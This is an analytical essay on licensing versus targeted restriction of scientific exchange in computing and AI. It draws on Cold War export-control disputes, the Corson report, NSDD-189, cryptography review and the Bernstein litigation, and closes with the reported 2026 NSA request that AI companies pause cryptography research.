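# Requiring justification for scientific exchange: licensing, targeted restriction and open research in AI and computing

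## What a justification requirement is, and how it differs from a targeted restriction

Research in computing and artificial intelligence depends on exchange. Researchers publish papers, post code, release data and trained models, and explain their methods to colleagues at conferences and on visits, and others check the results and build on them. Some of what they share can also help a foreign army, a criminal or a reckless developer, so governments have tried for decades to control part of this exchange. AI companies have tried controls of their own since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

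A *justification requirement* bars researchers from sharing work until they get permission or show sufficient reason. An example would be a law requiring a licence for every AI paper. A *targeted restriction* leaves researchers free to share, except for a narrow, defined class of items or recipients, as would a law barring the transfer of one chip-making process to one country.

Many rules fall between a justification requirement and a targeted restriction, and it is hard to tell from a rule's name which one it more closely resembles. An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technical information to a foreign country or person. In *prepublication review*, an agency, an employer or a panel examines a work before it is published. Officials can apply either one to a whole field or to a few items.

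### Four features

A justification requirement and a targeted restriction differ in their default, which is what happens when nobody acts. If the reviewing office closed for a month, a justification requirement would keep anything from being published that month, because publication requires approval. Under a targeted restriction, everything outside the listed class would still appear on time. In US constitutional law, a government order or licence system that blocks speech before it occurs is called a *prior restraint*.

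A justification requirement differs from a targeted restriction in who bears the burden of proof. Under a justification requirement, the researcher bears it and must often show that nobody will find a harmful use for the work. Under a targeted restriction, an official must show that the item belongs to the restricted class. This matters because whoever bears the burden loses the doubtful cases, and most of the interesting cases in research are doubtful.

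Controls also differ in how wide a class of information they cover. The US Atomic Energy Act had a "born secret" provision, under which all information about atomic energy counted as classified from the moment of its creation. This was a pure justification requirement, confined to one subject. American patent law screens inventions on all subjects, but release is still the default for most inventors. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) described how the Patent Office handles every application but refers only those with possible military uses to the defence agencies. In fiscal year 1979 it apparently referred about 5 per cent of more than 100,000 applications, and the reviews led to 243 new secrecy orders.

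Last, someone has to decide, whether a government office, a funder, an employer, a journal or the researcher. Under American export law, the exporter first decides whether a licence is necessary, and faces penalties for getting it wrong. A class that is narrow as written can therefore become wide in practice. In Raloff (1986), *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the physicist Robert Park blamed uncertainty about the rules for a "chilling effect" that led scientists to censor themselves.

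### What researchers exchange, and what they can take back

In a typical AI project, researchers change a familiar training method, train a model, compare it with similar models on standard tasks and write a paper. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane explains that other scientists also want the code, so they can repeat the experiment, and the model itself, so they can check that it performs as its makers claim. The model consists of code and *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run. AI is unusual among the sciences because the thing under study is also a working machine that outsiders can use.

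Researchers also exchange *algorithmic insights*, meaning knowledge of methods that get more AI capability from the same computing power, and they share a great deal in conversation. Almost none of this can be taken back afterwards.

| What researchers share | What a recipient gains | What the sharer can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and results | A journal can retract a paper, but readers keep their copies |
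| Code | A program to run or alter | The host can delete it, but downloads and altered versions remain |
| Data | Material for training and testing | The host can stop new downloads, but copies and models trained on them remain |
| Model weights | A working system | Nothing after an open release; an owner who only offers access over the internet can end it |
| Algorithmic insights | A better way to build systems | Nothing, since there is no file to delete |
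| Conversation | Answers, tips, practical skill | Nothing, though it usually reaches few people |

The strongest practical reason for control before release is that a wrongful release of weights is permanent, while a wrongful hold can be lifted later. But release is a matter of degree. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) separates the choices of what to release, when, and to whom. Complete openness was never the starting point. As the paper points out, few researchers or laboratories always publish fully runnable systems, often for practical and commercial reasons.

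### How the American compromise arose

The United States debated the question in the early 1980s, when the feared recipient was the Soviet Union. Two sets of export regulations were already in force: the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covered goods and technology with both civil and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covered weapons. Both required approval before anyone shared controlled technical data with a foreign national, in writing or in speech, unless an exemption applied. Officials had mostly applied them to hardware and obviously military information, but in 1980 they began applying them to scientific meetings and visitors.

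Wallerstein collected the disputes but warned that he could not verify every detail. In February 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a magnetic form of computer storage, that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from the Communist bloc. In December 1980 the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast integrated circuits suggested that export rules might govern unclassified research results, and that only citizens and immigrants should work on the research. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested. They wrote that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole programme, which would be self-defeating because most university scientists would change fields rather than accept such constraints.

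A year later, the State Department wanted conditions on a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, to four American universities. He could discuss theory, but he could not visit industrial sites or see any research the Defense Department funded, classified or not. Stanford answered that it could not receive him on those terms, and the parties never reached a compromise. The largest clash came in August 1982 at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. With less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department blocked the presentation of papers because Soviet and other foreign scientists would attend. Authors eventually withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

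The officials believed that the American military lead was shrinking, and that the work of scientists at the research frontier was now closer to weapons than they realised. Much new work in microelectronics, robotics and cryptography was also commercial, so the government could no longer rely on secrecy clauses in its own contracts.

A panel led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, examined these claims for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. The National Academies published its findings as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale and that some of the losses had done damage, but it traced very little of this to universities. Among the serious losses it studied, it found no documented case that resulted directly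 from open scientific communication. Equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade were more important sources of loss.

Critics disputed that finding. Raloff reported that the Defense Department later claimed, based on Soviet estimates, that data from some 35 conferences had saved Soviet military research about 100 person-years of effort. If the figure is right, open meetings helped Soviet weapons research, though 100 person-years over several years is a modest gain for a superpower.

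The panel also distinguished written results from *know-how*, the practical steps that turn a principle into a product. Know-how, it argued, rarely travels in papers or short talks. A visitor acquires it through long, hands-on work with a research team, so the danger lay in extended participation and much less in a lecture or a glimpse of equipment. (Open model weights do not fit this picture well. Whoever downloads them has a working product at once, without an apprenticeship and without learning how to make another.)

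From this the panel drew a test. It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
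- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

The test is demanding because research must meet all of its conditions. Work on monoclonal antibodies moved fast but failed because it had no prospect of a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had plain military value, but it failed too because the field had matured. The clearest remaining candidate was a part of microelectronics where university research fed directly into manufacturing.

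Even there the panel wanted mild measures. It said the government should consider classifying work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For the remaining "gray area", a research contract could bar nationals of named countries from direct participation and give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a manuscript. The panel did not want EAR or ITAR used for gray-area research, and it wanted agencies to count every restriction they imposed. It doubted that other fields could copy the voluntary scheme under which the National Security Agency reviewed cryptography papers.

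The panel also did not accept a list merely because it was called targeted. It called for drastic cuts to the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages. Part of the list was secret, so some of the people who had to comply with it could not read all of it.

The panel's general argument was that "security by accomplishment" served the country better than security by secrecy. Secrets leak, and other people make the same discoveries. Often the most useful fact about a technology is that it works at all, which is hard to hide. Controls also drive able people out of the fields that matter most to defence. For this argument the panel relied on judgement and on examples, such as the growth of the electronics industry after information about transistors spread freely. Later studies have provided far more evidence of the harm secrecy does than the panel had.

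### NSDD-189 and its limits

In February 1983 the White House ordered a study of technology transfer policy. On 21 September 1985 President Reagan's administration set the policy for universities in a one-page directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. It defines *fundamental research* as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, where owners or governments ordinarily restrict the results.

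For such research the directive made classification the means of control. An agency must decide whether the work needs classification before it awards a grant or contract, and must periodically review its awards. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it. Openness is therefore the default, and the burden is on the agency to act early and through a formal procedure. The editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* in *Physics Today* welcomed the directive as "a milestone".

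The corresponding rule in export law is the *fundamental research exemption*, which excludes research intended for open publication from export controls. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes NSDD-189 as still current and the exemption as the basis for American universities' collaboration with foreign scientists.

The directive's protection has gaps. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not protect AI research that a company funds itself. It keeps research unrestricted only "to the maximum extent possible", and its ban on other restrictions has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes". Stephen Gould of the American Association for the Advancement of Science noted in 1986 that the Arms Export Control Act could be one of those statutes, since ITAR did not then explicitly exempt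 fundamental research. Congress can also put a whole subject under stricter rules. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Congress did so with satellites, including research satellites.

The definition is also partly circular. Research counts as fundamental because its results are ordinarily made public, so a researcher who accepts a restriction can lose the protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, EAR and ITAR do not cover fundamental research results as long as those results are not subject to government prepublication review. A mild review clause of the kind Corson's panel proposed could therefore make export rules apply again. Agencies also disagreed about what the term meant. One Energy Department security official told Raloff that at least ten definitions were probably in use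 there.

More recent controls restrict recipients rather than publication. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains that Congress has barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research in collaboration with institutions on a published list, which an expansion in July 2026 brought to 130 names. This is a targeted restriction in form, but it becomes less narrow as the list grows, and the expansion added prominent civilian universities.

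### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the breadth of a review requirement affects the errors reviewers make. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers, of which 10 are dangerous. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous papers they read and wrongly hold back 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They can read all 10,000 papers, or only a class of 200 that contains 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

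| | Review of everything | Review of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 10,000 | 200 |
| Dangerous papers caught | 8 | 6.4 |
| Dangerous papers missed | 2 | 3.6 |
| Harmless papers wrongly held | about 500 | about 10 |

Extending review from the class to the whole field catches 1.6 more dangerous papers and wrongly holds about 490 more harmless ones, or about 306 for each additional dangerous paper caught. Universal review is therefore better than targeted review only if one dangerous paper does more harm than about 306 wrongful holds. Targeted review is better than no review if a dangerous paper does more harm than only 1.5 wrongful holds.

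The figure of 306 has a simple structure. It is the rate of wrongful holds divided by the rate of catches, multiplied by the number of harmless papers per dangerous paper outside the class:

(0.05 ÷ 0.80) × (9,798 ÷ 2) ≈ 306

The case for targeted restriction therefore depends a good deal on how well the restricted class captures the dangerous papers. If it held only 5 of the 10, the threshold would fall to about 122, and universal review would look more attractive. Doubt that anyone can predict where danger will arise is a real argument for universal review.

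However, the calculation omits two factors that raise the threshold. The first is delay. Universal review delays 9,800 more papers, and if each delay does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful hold, the threshold rises to about 367. The second is that reviewers will behave differently under the two rules. Under a justification requirement, they must hold any paper whose author cannot show that it is safe, so they will catch more dangerous papers but also hold more safe ones. If they catch 95 per cent of dangerous papers and wrongly hold 20 per cent of safe ones, while the targeted reviewers work as before, the threshold is about 641.

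### Why the same sum divides people

Someone who fears a catastrophe as bad as a billion wrongful holds would find universal review worthwhile if publishing a dangerous paper had more than about one chance in three million of causing it. A second person, who thinks the worst a paper could do is help a wave of fraud as bad as 50 wrongful holds, rejects universal review but still accepts targeted review. Better reviewers would not settle their disagreement. Cutting the rate of wrongful holds from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower the threshold for universal review to about 61 wrongful holds, which is still above the second person's 50, while the first person's concern already met the higher threshold.

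Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such disagreements to beliefs about risk, efficacy and future needs, each of which changes the calculation. Someone who thinks a rival group will soon publish the same result expects most holds to achieve little. If only one hold in ten prevents the harm, the threshold becomes about 3,060. Someone else may value even a short delay because it gives defenders time to prepare, as it does in computer security. A person who expects far more dangerous systems soon may want review procedures in place now, whatever the calculation shows for this year's papers. Restriction can also concentrate control over AI in a few rich companies and countries, and anyone who worries about that will consider each wrongful hold more harmful.

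A large enough catastrophe does not necessarily justify universal review, because some of the wrongly held papers might have helped to prevent it by exposing a flaw or supplying a defence. If more than about one in 306 of them would have averted as much harm as one dangerous paper causes, universal review does more harm than good, however large the catastrophe. Corson's panel reasoned similarly about Soviet arms, counting lost research as a loss of security. A defender of review can reply that a held paper is usually delayed rather than lost, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The strength of that reply depends on how long the holds last and whether the defence arrives in time.

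## Cryptography: review of papers, licences for code, and the NSA's 2026 request

In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, the same paper is often both dangerous and protective. Publishing a flaw in a cipher helps anyone who wants to read other people's messages, but it also warns the cipher's users that they need a new one.

American officials have tried to control cryptography research by reviewing papers and licensing code. In December 2026 newspapers reported that officials had also asked two AI companies to pause such research. The National Security Agency (NSA) had the most at stake each time, because good public ciphers help it protect the secret communications of the United States but make it harder to decipher the communications of foreign governments.

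### A letter, a secrecy order and two grants

Until the mid-1970s, governments had strong cryptography largely to themselves. Then university computer scientists began devising ciphers that anyone could use, and in 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled several papers on the subject for a symposium. Wallerstein (1982) recounted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a letter then reached IEEE headquarters, warning that the authors and the society might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address.

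The legal threat was weak, because neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to bar anyone from publishing unclassified cryptography, and the arms export law covered a public talk only on a broad reading. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium and the government took no action. Even so, faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers, to ensure the universities would support the speaker. Admiral B. R. Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

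In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Davida risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason, set no end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. The inventors had no obvious remedy other than publicity. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage, and officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

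Research grants gave the NSA a less public way to influence cryptography research. In May 1977, after a visit from two NSA representatives, an officer of the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but warned that the foundation would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a cipher that still protects much of the internet. The NSA had decided that openly publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men talk to the agency about funding instead. The dispute reached the front page of the New York Times that August. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, interpreted it as the end of mathematicians' freedom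 from the kind of government control that physicists had been under since Los Alamos.

The NSF funded both men, but with conditions. Adleman's award of December 1980 required him to report any result that might need classification and to withhold it for up to sixty days while officials examined it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the clause conflicted with its own policy. It also argued that the clause was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Nobody had refused Rivest funding, but the negotiation delayed his grant by a year. He received it in September 1981, about thirteen months after Inman's letter, once the two sides had agreed on different wording.

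### The voluntary scheme

According to Wallerstein, the government wanted review partly because foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA could not break, or learn from published research that their own ciphers were weak. Publication might also endanger American codes, which stayed in service for decades. In 1982 the government still used some encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030. A theoretical result could shorten the life of equipment that would be slow to replace. But American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication and needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

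In 1980 the American Council on Education, using NSF money, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to send the NSA every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined the term, before publication. This would have required a whole field to justify publishing its work. The group rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

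*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), published in *Communications of the ACM*, proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return each one promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Submission would be voluntary, and neither authors nor publishers would have to do what the agency asked.

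Davida, who had been subject to a secrecy order three years earlier, was the group's only dissenter. He opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that cryptography needed government control.

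By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA found national security implications in two of them and resolved both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved.

These figures are good evidence that light review can work, but the conditions were unusual. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and understood the papers. Wallerstein doubted that other fields had these advantages. The sample is also self-selected, because an author who expected trouble from the NSA could choose not to contact it.

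The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published despite the scheme because the journal and the agency received manuscripts at the same time. It expected the danger to grow as more researchers entered the field. The criticism is fair, because voluntary review handled routine papers smoothly but could not stop a determined author from publishing a very dangerous result, the case officials feared most.

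### Daniel Bernstein asks for permission

The scheme for reviewing papers remained voluntary, so Davida's fear did not come true in the form he described. Compulsion came instead through export law, which treated encryption as a weapon. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) noted that officials had already used that law's rules on technical data against academic research.

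In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption method he called Snuffle, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He had described it both in a paper with equations and in *source code*, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. He later added instructions in English that restated the code almost line by line. Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export any of the three versions. After a long exchange of letters failed to establish what the rules covered, Bernstein sued.

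In June 1995, while the suit was under way, the department conceded that he could publish the paper, but not the code or the instructions. This concession weakened the security case for the licence, since a competent programmer abroad could read the paper and write the code. The government still held its position on software when the appeal judges heard the case in December 1997, according to a transcript from EFF, a digital rights group.

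In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which wrote new regulations. Under these rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. An author could publish the code in a printed book without a licence, but needed one to publish it on a floppy disk. The government also reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan. Other software was exempt if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research, the category that NSDD-189 protected, but encryption software did not qualify for these exemptions.

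Bernstein supported his case with statements from people who had been affected by the rules. The State Department had found one man in violation for posting an encryption program online, and another had been the target of a criminal investigation. Peter Junger, a law professor, said he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. These witnesses were on Bernstein's side, and their statements do not show how common such trouble was, but Junger's account illustrates how the rules could suppress publication even when no licence was refused.

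### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

A district judge ruled for Bernstein three times. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with her, two to one, and Fletcher wrote the main opinion.

She began with the Supreme Court's rule that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against it. Because that label alone does not decide a case, she also considered the harms of licensing speech. Licensing encourages people to censor themselves and lets officials hide abuses of their power. A speaker may therefore sometimes challenge a licensing law as written, without first applying for a licence. For such a challenge, the law must give an official substantial power to suppress speech because of its content and must be closely enough connected to expression.

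The extent of the official's power was the easier question. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with American national security and foreign policy interests, and the regulations gave no more specific guidance. Fletcher thought this "little better than no constraint at all". The government promised that its officials would not discriminate by content, but she thought the promise was irrelevant because people who face an official with unlimited discretion will censor themselves even if he never abuses it.

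The harder question was whether encryption code is expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and use it to express ideas and methods. A computer cannot use it until another program, a compiler, has translated it. The government argued that code also makes a machine do something. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection merely because it also has a use, though it added that much software is not expressive. The fact that the rules covered only exports did not help the government, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, regardless of who was listening.

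The final step was to check the licensing procedure against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case of 1965. Maryland had required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval before they showed a film. The Supreme Court struck down the system and set out the safeguards that such a scheme needs:

- The censor may hold up the speech only for a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
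- The censor must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.

The encryption rules failed every requirement. Officials had to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, but it only had to answer "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision, so the government never had to justify a refusal to a judge. The majority concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

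The Freedman safeguards allow some licensing, but they would greatly change a justification requirement. The researcher could publish once the short review period ended unless the agency objected, and an agency that objected would have to prove its case. The default and the burden of proof would then be close to those of a targeted restriction, and the main remaining drawback would be the delay.

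Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption code is mainly a tool for scrambling messages. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but, as Internet Library reported, also found merit in the dissent. Bernstein had challenged the rules as written. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* explained that the decision therefore invalidated them for all source code, not just his.

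### The withdrawn opinion and the rules of 2000

The ruling stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and he withdrew the opinion. Fletcher's reasoning is still the fullest judicial treatment of a licence for scientific code, but it is not binding precedent.

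The larger panel never ruled on the merits, because the Commerce Department relaxed its regulations in January 2000. After that, authors could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence or prior review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address.

Junger had meanwhile brought his own case, *Junger v. Daley*. He taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him print them in a textbook but required a licence for the electronic version. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also let courts consider what code does when they weigh the government's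 interest in controlling it. It did not decide whether the licence rules were lawful, and sent the case back to the district court because the rules had changed.

A binding precedent protects source code as speech in one part of the country, but no binding decision holds that requiring a licence for it is unconstitutional. The argument that code is speech because people can read it fits source code much better than model weights, which nobody can read.

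### The NSA's request of 2026

Most secure connections on the internet rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody is known to have built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics. Several depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

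On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on these lattice problems, describing a theoretical attack that its unreleased models had found. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reported that the company had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers earlier that month. After publication, a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the papers. According to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*, the group had 21 members, including researchers from MIT, Stanford, Cornell and Johns Hopkins. It concluded that the attack would take more computation than known attacks and so threatened no standard in use, a conclusion that anyone with the necessary mathematics could check.

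The next warning concerned results that few people had seen. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that affected the security of some ciphers already in use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum ciphers. That night eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in a joint statement, which Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) called rare. In a Wall Street Journal story carried as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an unnamed American official confirmed that the warning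 was about a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers.

On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had gone further in private and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency made the request some weeks earlier, before rumours of a broken cipher spread online. It wanted any further work done by a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Faisal attributed the story to the New York Times alone, but KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had reported it too. As of 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

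The next day, the companies said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not mention a pause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement alongside theirs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as calling it critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. The companies have therefore confirmed that they consult the government about disclosure, but the only sources for the request to stop research are still unnamed.

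OpenAI may already have stopped some of this work. According to Faisal, The Information reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told researchers in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

Outside experts had to guess at what the companies had found. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the ciphers singled out in the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves could be attacked without a quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers use that word more loosely than others do. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare,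 had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy.

The claims of that week had very different support:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice papers contain no practical attack | Anthropic and a named group of cryptographers, who assessed the published papers |
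| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies and the US government, on the record |
| There is a discovery, and it is new and valid | Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on the record |
| RSA-2048, the common form of RSA, is intact | Two unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| The elliptic curve P-256 is affected | An unnamed source of Schneier's, and Valsorda's inference |
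| OpenAI told staff in mid-November to stop such work | A report in The Information |
| The NSA asked both companies to pause | Unnamed people, in the New York Times and the Financial Times |

Whitehouse's remark comes from heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which took it from the Financial Times. The remark matters because he is a named official of another government, but he vouched only for the discovery and gave no details that others could check.

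### How much silence protects

The NSA has not publicly defended a pause, so its argument has to be inferred from what it and others have said about disclosure. One person who knew of the findings told the Financial Times that publishing the specifics could give criminals an opportunity, according to Sina Finance's *英媒：AI巨头研究成果引发美安全局的加密警告 但未攻破RSA* (2026). The agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. This makes disclosure unusually hard to undo, because anyone who has stored old messages can try a published attack on them, and no later upgrade will protect those messages.

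The traditional reply is that cryptographers find weak ciphers by attacking them in public. NIST chose its post-quantum standards through an open contest in which designers published their ciphers and rivals tried to break them. One candidate, SIKE, survived for years and reached the fourth round. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version of it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE never became a standard, but governments and banks might depend on it today if only its designers' colleagues had been allowed to study it.

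The SIKE attack did users little harm because few people relied on the cipher yet, but an attack on elliptic curves would expose a large part of the world's traffic on the day it appeared. The record of open contests strongly supports letting researchers attack a cipher publicly before it is widely used. It gives much weaker support for publishing every detail of an attack on a cipher that people cannot replace for years.

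Officials can also choose something between silence and full publication. They can tell users which cipher is weak and keep the attack itself secret. A simple model with invented numbers helps to compare the choices. Suppose that users need 36 months to replace a cipher if they do not know whether it is affected, and 24 months if they do. Suppose also that hostile researchers, working alone, would take 24 months on average to find the attack, and are equally likely to find it in any month. If *T* is the time users need and *w* is the attackers' average wait, the expected time for which attackers have the method while people still use the cipher is

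*T* − *w*(1 − e^(−*T*/*w*))

| What officials release | Users' replacement time | Attackers' average wait | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 36 months | 24 months | about 17 months |
| The name of the cipher | 24 months | 24 months | about 9 months |
| The full attack | 24 months | none | 24 months |

With these numbers, silence is better than full publication, and it stays better unless hostile researchers would find the attack within about 13 months on average. Naming the cipher is better than either. It gives attackers a hint, but silence would be better only if the hint cut their average wait from 24 months to under about 7. The model leaves out stored messages and treats one hostile government with the method as just as harmful as a thousand criminals with it. Both simplifications make full publication look less harmful than it is.

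The main question is how soon someone else will find the same weakness. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. This suggests that any group with comparable AI models could find the same weakness fairly soon, which would weaken the case for long secrecy and make a fast upgrade more important.

It also makes NIST's vagueness hard to defend. NIST urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum ciphers, but Soghoian complained that it named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He feared a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and pointed out that hurried changes can bring down important systems. Organisations that must choose which systems to fix first need to know which cipher is weakest. An official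 could answer that users must replace RSA and elliptic curves in any case and already know what to move to, but that is a reasonable answer only for an organisation that can replace everything at once.

The vagueness also did immediate harm. Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). By 5 December, an American official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

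### Pausing the research itself

All of this concerns what to publish. The reported request went further by asking the companies to stop most of the research. In 1981 the NSA asked to see finished manuscripts, and authors could ignore its advice. A pause takes effect before there are any results, so nobody can review them or weigh their value.

Disclosure cannot be undone, which is a good reason to guard a dangerous result but a weaker reason not to look for one. OpenAI and Anthropic point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so finding them did not create the danger. The companies gave the government the chance to warn people, and if they had stopped such work a year earlier, the call for a faster upgrade might not have come. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and member of the review group, wants researchers to test existing ciphers with the most capable AI models, because the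 tests would either strengthen confidence in the ciphers or expose flaws before malicious actors find them.

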